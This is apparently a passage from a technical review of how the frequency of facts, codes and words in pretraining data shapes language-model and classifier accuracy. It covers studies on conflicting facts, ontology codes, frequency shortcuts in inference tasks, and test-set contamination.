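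Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, looked further out, in web pages that the usual quality filters remove from pretraining data. They wrote 1,094 questions about facts on which two sources disagree and put them to 32 models:

| Model | Gave neither account, or a wrong answer | Gave one account | Gave both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.4% | 45.3% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | 47.4% | 50.4% |
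| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% | 52.2% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 8.5% | 59.2% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 81.4% | 17.0% | 1.7% |

The strongest models rarely missed a fact entirely. But these facts were probably less obscure than the pages they came from, because Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative sources such as Wikipedia supported both answers. One question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth.

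The pattern in the middle column resembles class imbalance in what the model has memorized. When more pages supported the less common account, models were more likely to give both. A prompted classifier could similarly miss unusual forms of a class. It might associate fraud mainly with stolen cards and miss a report about a forged signature, even though "fraud" is a common word.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by the Google researchers Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, describes failures on rare, specialised and culturally specific knowledge as persistent despite larger models. That is compatible with the newer results if most of the remaining failures are in recalling what the models have learned. The last row of the table suggests that small models also fail to learn such knowledge.

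### Codes that nobody can guess

To interpret an identifier like GO:0001822, the Gene Ontology's code for kidney development, a model must have seen the code next to its meaning, because the code itself, unlike a name such as "hijacking", gives no clue to its meaning. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) tested four models by giving them concept names and asking for the codes. GPT-4 got 37% right for a shortened list of ICD-10 medical codes, 13% for the Gene Ontology, and about 1% each for Wikidata and an ontology of anatomy.

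The researchers had no access to the training data, so they used Google to count web pages that contain both a concept's name and its code. They sorted the concepts into 50 groups by that count and calculated rank correlations, where 1 means that two orderings agree perfectly. They also took the 500 codes that each model repeated most often and checked whether the more frequent groups supplied more than their share. The results for ICD-10 were:

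| Model | Accuracy | Correlation of accuracy with web frequency | Correlation of repeated answers with web frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0.6% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.5% | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.9% | 0.93 | none |
| GPT-4 | 37.5% | 0.92 | none |

All four models did better on codes that are common on the web, with a correlation of 0.98 for GPT-4 on the Gene Ontology. When the weaker models got a code wrong, they also tended to give a well-known one instead, much as a fine-tuned classifier tends to predict its frequent classes. GPT-3.5 did this for the Gene Ontology but not for ICD-10, and GPT-4 did it for neither.

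Rarity in the pretraining data can hurt accuracy on a label in two ways. The model may have learned less about the label, and its scores may be biased towards more familiar ones. An adjustment like contextual calibration could in principle correct the bias, but GPT-4 had only the first problem, which can be fixed by looking the code up but not by adjusting scores. Lookup also helped with trivia. When Kandpal and colleagues put the right Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt, accuracy rose most on questions about the rarest facts, and it was then higher for rare facts than for common ones. The medical coding system that searches ICD's index probably owes its lead on rare codes to this kind of lookup.

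### Fine-tuning does not remove the effect

A fine-tuned classifier starts from pretrained weights, so the pretraining data can influence its errors too. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) studied the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*. For example, "X whispers to Y" implies "X talks to Y", but not the reverse. General verbs such as "talk" are usually more common than specific ones such as "whisper". In the four datasets they examined, the verb in the second sentence was therefore more frequent on average when that sentence followed from the first.

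A model can use that pattern as a shortcut. To measure how much it does, Cheng and colleagues split a test set into pairs where word frequency points to the right answer and pairs where it points to the wrong one. They then compared the AUC of each model before and after fine-tuning on a separate inference dataset:

| Model | Frequency points the right way | Frequency points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
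| Llama 3 8B | 0.740 → 0.852 | 0.617 → 0.625 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 0.735 → 0.808 | 0.650 → 0.622 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.653 → 0.836 | 0.572 → 0.588 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.843 → 0.853 | 0.706 → 0.697 |

All four models relied on the shortcut before fine-tuning and relied on it more afterwards. For Llama 3 8B, the gap between easy and hard pairs grew from 12.3 points to 22.7, mostly because the model improved on the easy pairs while barely changing on the hard ones. The effect was small for the 70B model, the only large one tested.

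These are frequencies of input words rather than labels, and the researchers took them from a general word list rather than the models' training data. The result still matters for rare classes. If the bank's fraud reports use rarer words than its ordinary messages, fine-tuning could teach a classifier to detect rare words instead of fraud, and it would then miss a fraud report written in common words.

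### What a correlation with frequency can show

Averaging makes the relationship look tighter than it is. Bombieri's correlation of 0.98 is between 50 groups, so it is weak evidence of how well web frequency predicts the result for any one code. Rare concepts also differ from common ones in other ways. The night snake may be hard for CLIP because few captions mention it, because it looks like other snakes, or both. Experiments that change the pretraining data can separate these causes, but few have followed Kandpal's at that scale because training a large model twice is expensive.

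*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) trained small models, with 163 million parameters, from scratch on parts of the open corpus behind OLMo-2, and tested them on questions such as which of two countries is larger. Because the corpus is public, the researchers could count every word. But models of that size could not reliably learn rare facts from natural text, so the researchers had to add synthetic comparisons to the training data. The models in this kind of controlled experiment therefore differ in both size and training data from the models that people actually prompt.

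For closed models, the counts are always estimates from some substitute:

- Kandpal and colleagues scaled up counts from an open web corpus to stand in for GPT-3's training data.
- Bombieri and colleagues used Google, and checked it against PubMed, a biomedical library that was part of Pythia's training data. The two counts had a rank correlation of 0.80.
- Calderon and colleagues used the number of visits to a Wikipedia page as a measure of popularity.

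Counts from one web collection are a reasonable substitute for counts from another because the collections resemble one another. Kandpal's document counts had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 across five text corpora, and Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 for concepts in four image datasets. This is weaker evidence about current models, because developers can deliberately repeat or rebalance parts of their data. Attempts at balance do not always succeed, however. Parashar and colleagues describe an image dataset whose makers ran 500,000 searches and capped each at 20,000 pictures, but over half of the searches returned fewer than 50.

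None of these studies sorts the classes of a single task by both kinds of frequency and then compares a prompted model with a fine-tuned one in each of the four groups. That experiment would test the two-by-two table directly, and open corpora like OLMo-2's make it possible.

### Whether models have already seen the test

Public test sets raise a different problem, because the pretraining data may contain the test items themselves. If they appear there with their labels, the model's score is not a valid measure of classification. Similar pictures or reports are not a problem, because prompting is supposed to draw on such material.

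ImageNet's photographs and the pretraining images of CLIP and similar models came from the web, so some overlap is likely. To test its effect, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to their test sets from a pretraining set of 200 million and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy dropped substantially but still increased with the logarithm of a concept's frequency in the pretraining data. Overlap therefore seems to inflate zero-shot scores without causing the frequency trend. Some of the drop may also come from training on a quarter less data.

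The inflation is less of a concern in the ImageNet-LT comparisons because the fine-tuned classifiers started from the same CLIP weights as the prompted model.

The terrorism database is a harder case because its summaries have been online for years and news reports describe the same events. Every attack in Meher's test set took place between 2017 and 2020, long before the release of Gemini 3 Flash, so the model's training data could describe any of them. The same is true of ModernBERT, released in 2024, but a large model can memorize many more individual events than a small one. Gemini's lead over ConfliBERT on hijackings may be a single attack, in which case memorizing one event would be enough to produce it.

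Private test data, such as the archives that Pangakis and Wolken used, mostly avoid this problem. Only approved researchers can download MIMIC's hospital notes, so contamination is an unlikely explanation for the rare-code results in medical coding. When the test set is public, researchers can look for signs that a model has memorized it. Bombieri and colleagues describe a method based on the fact that a text new to a model tends to contain a few words to which the model gave a very low probability, while a text from its training data is less likely to. The method requires access to the model's probabilities. A simpler check for the terrorism database would be to score the models only on attacks that happened after their training data ended.
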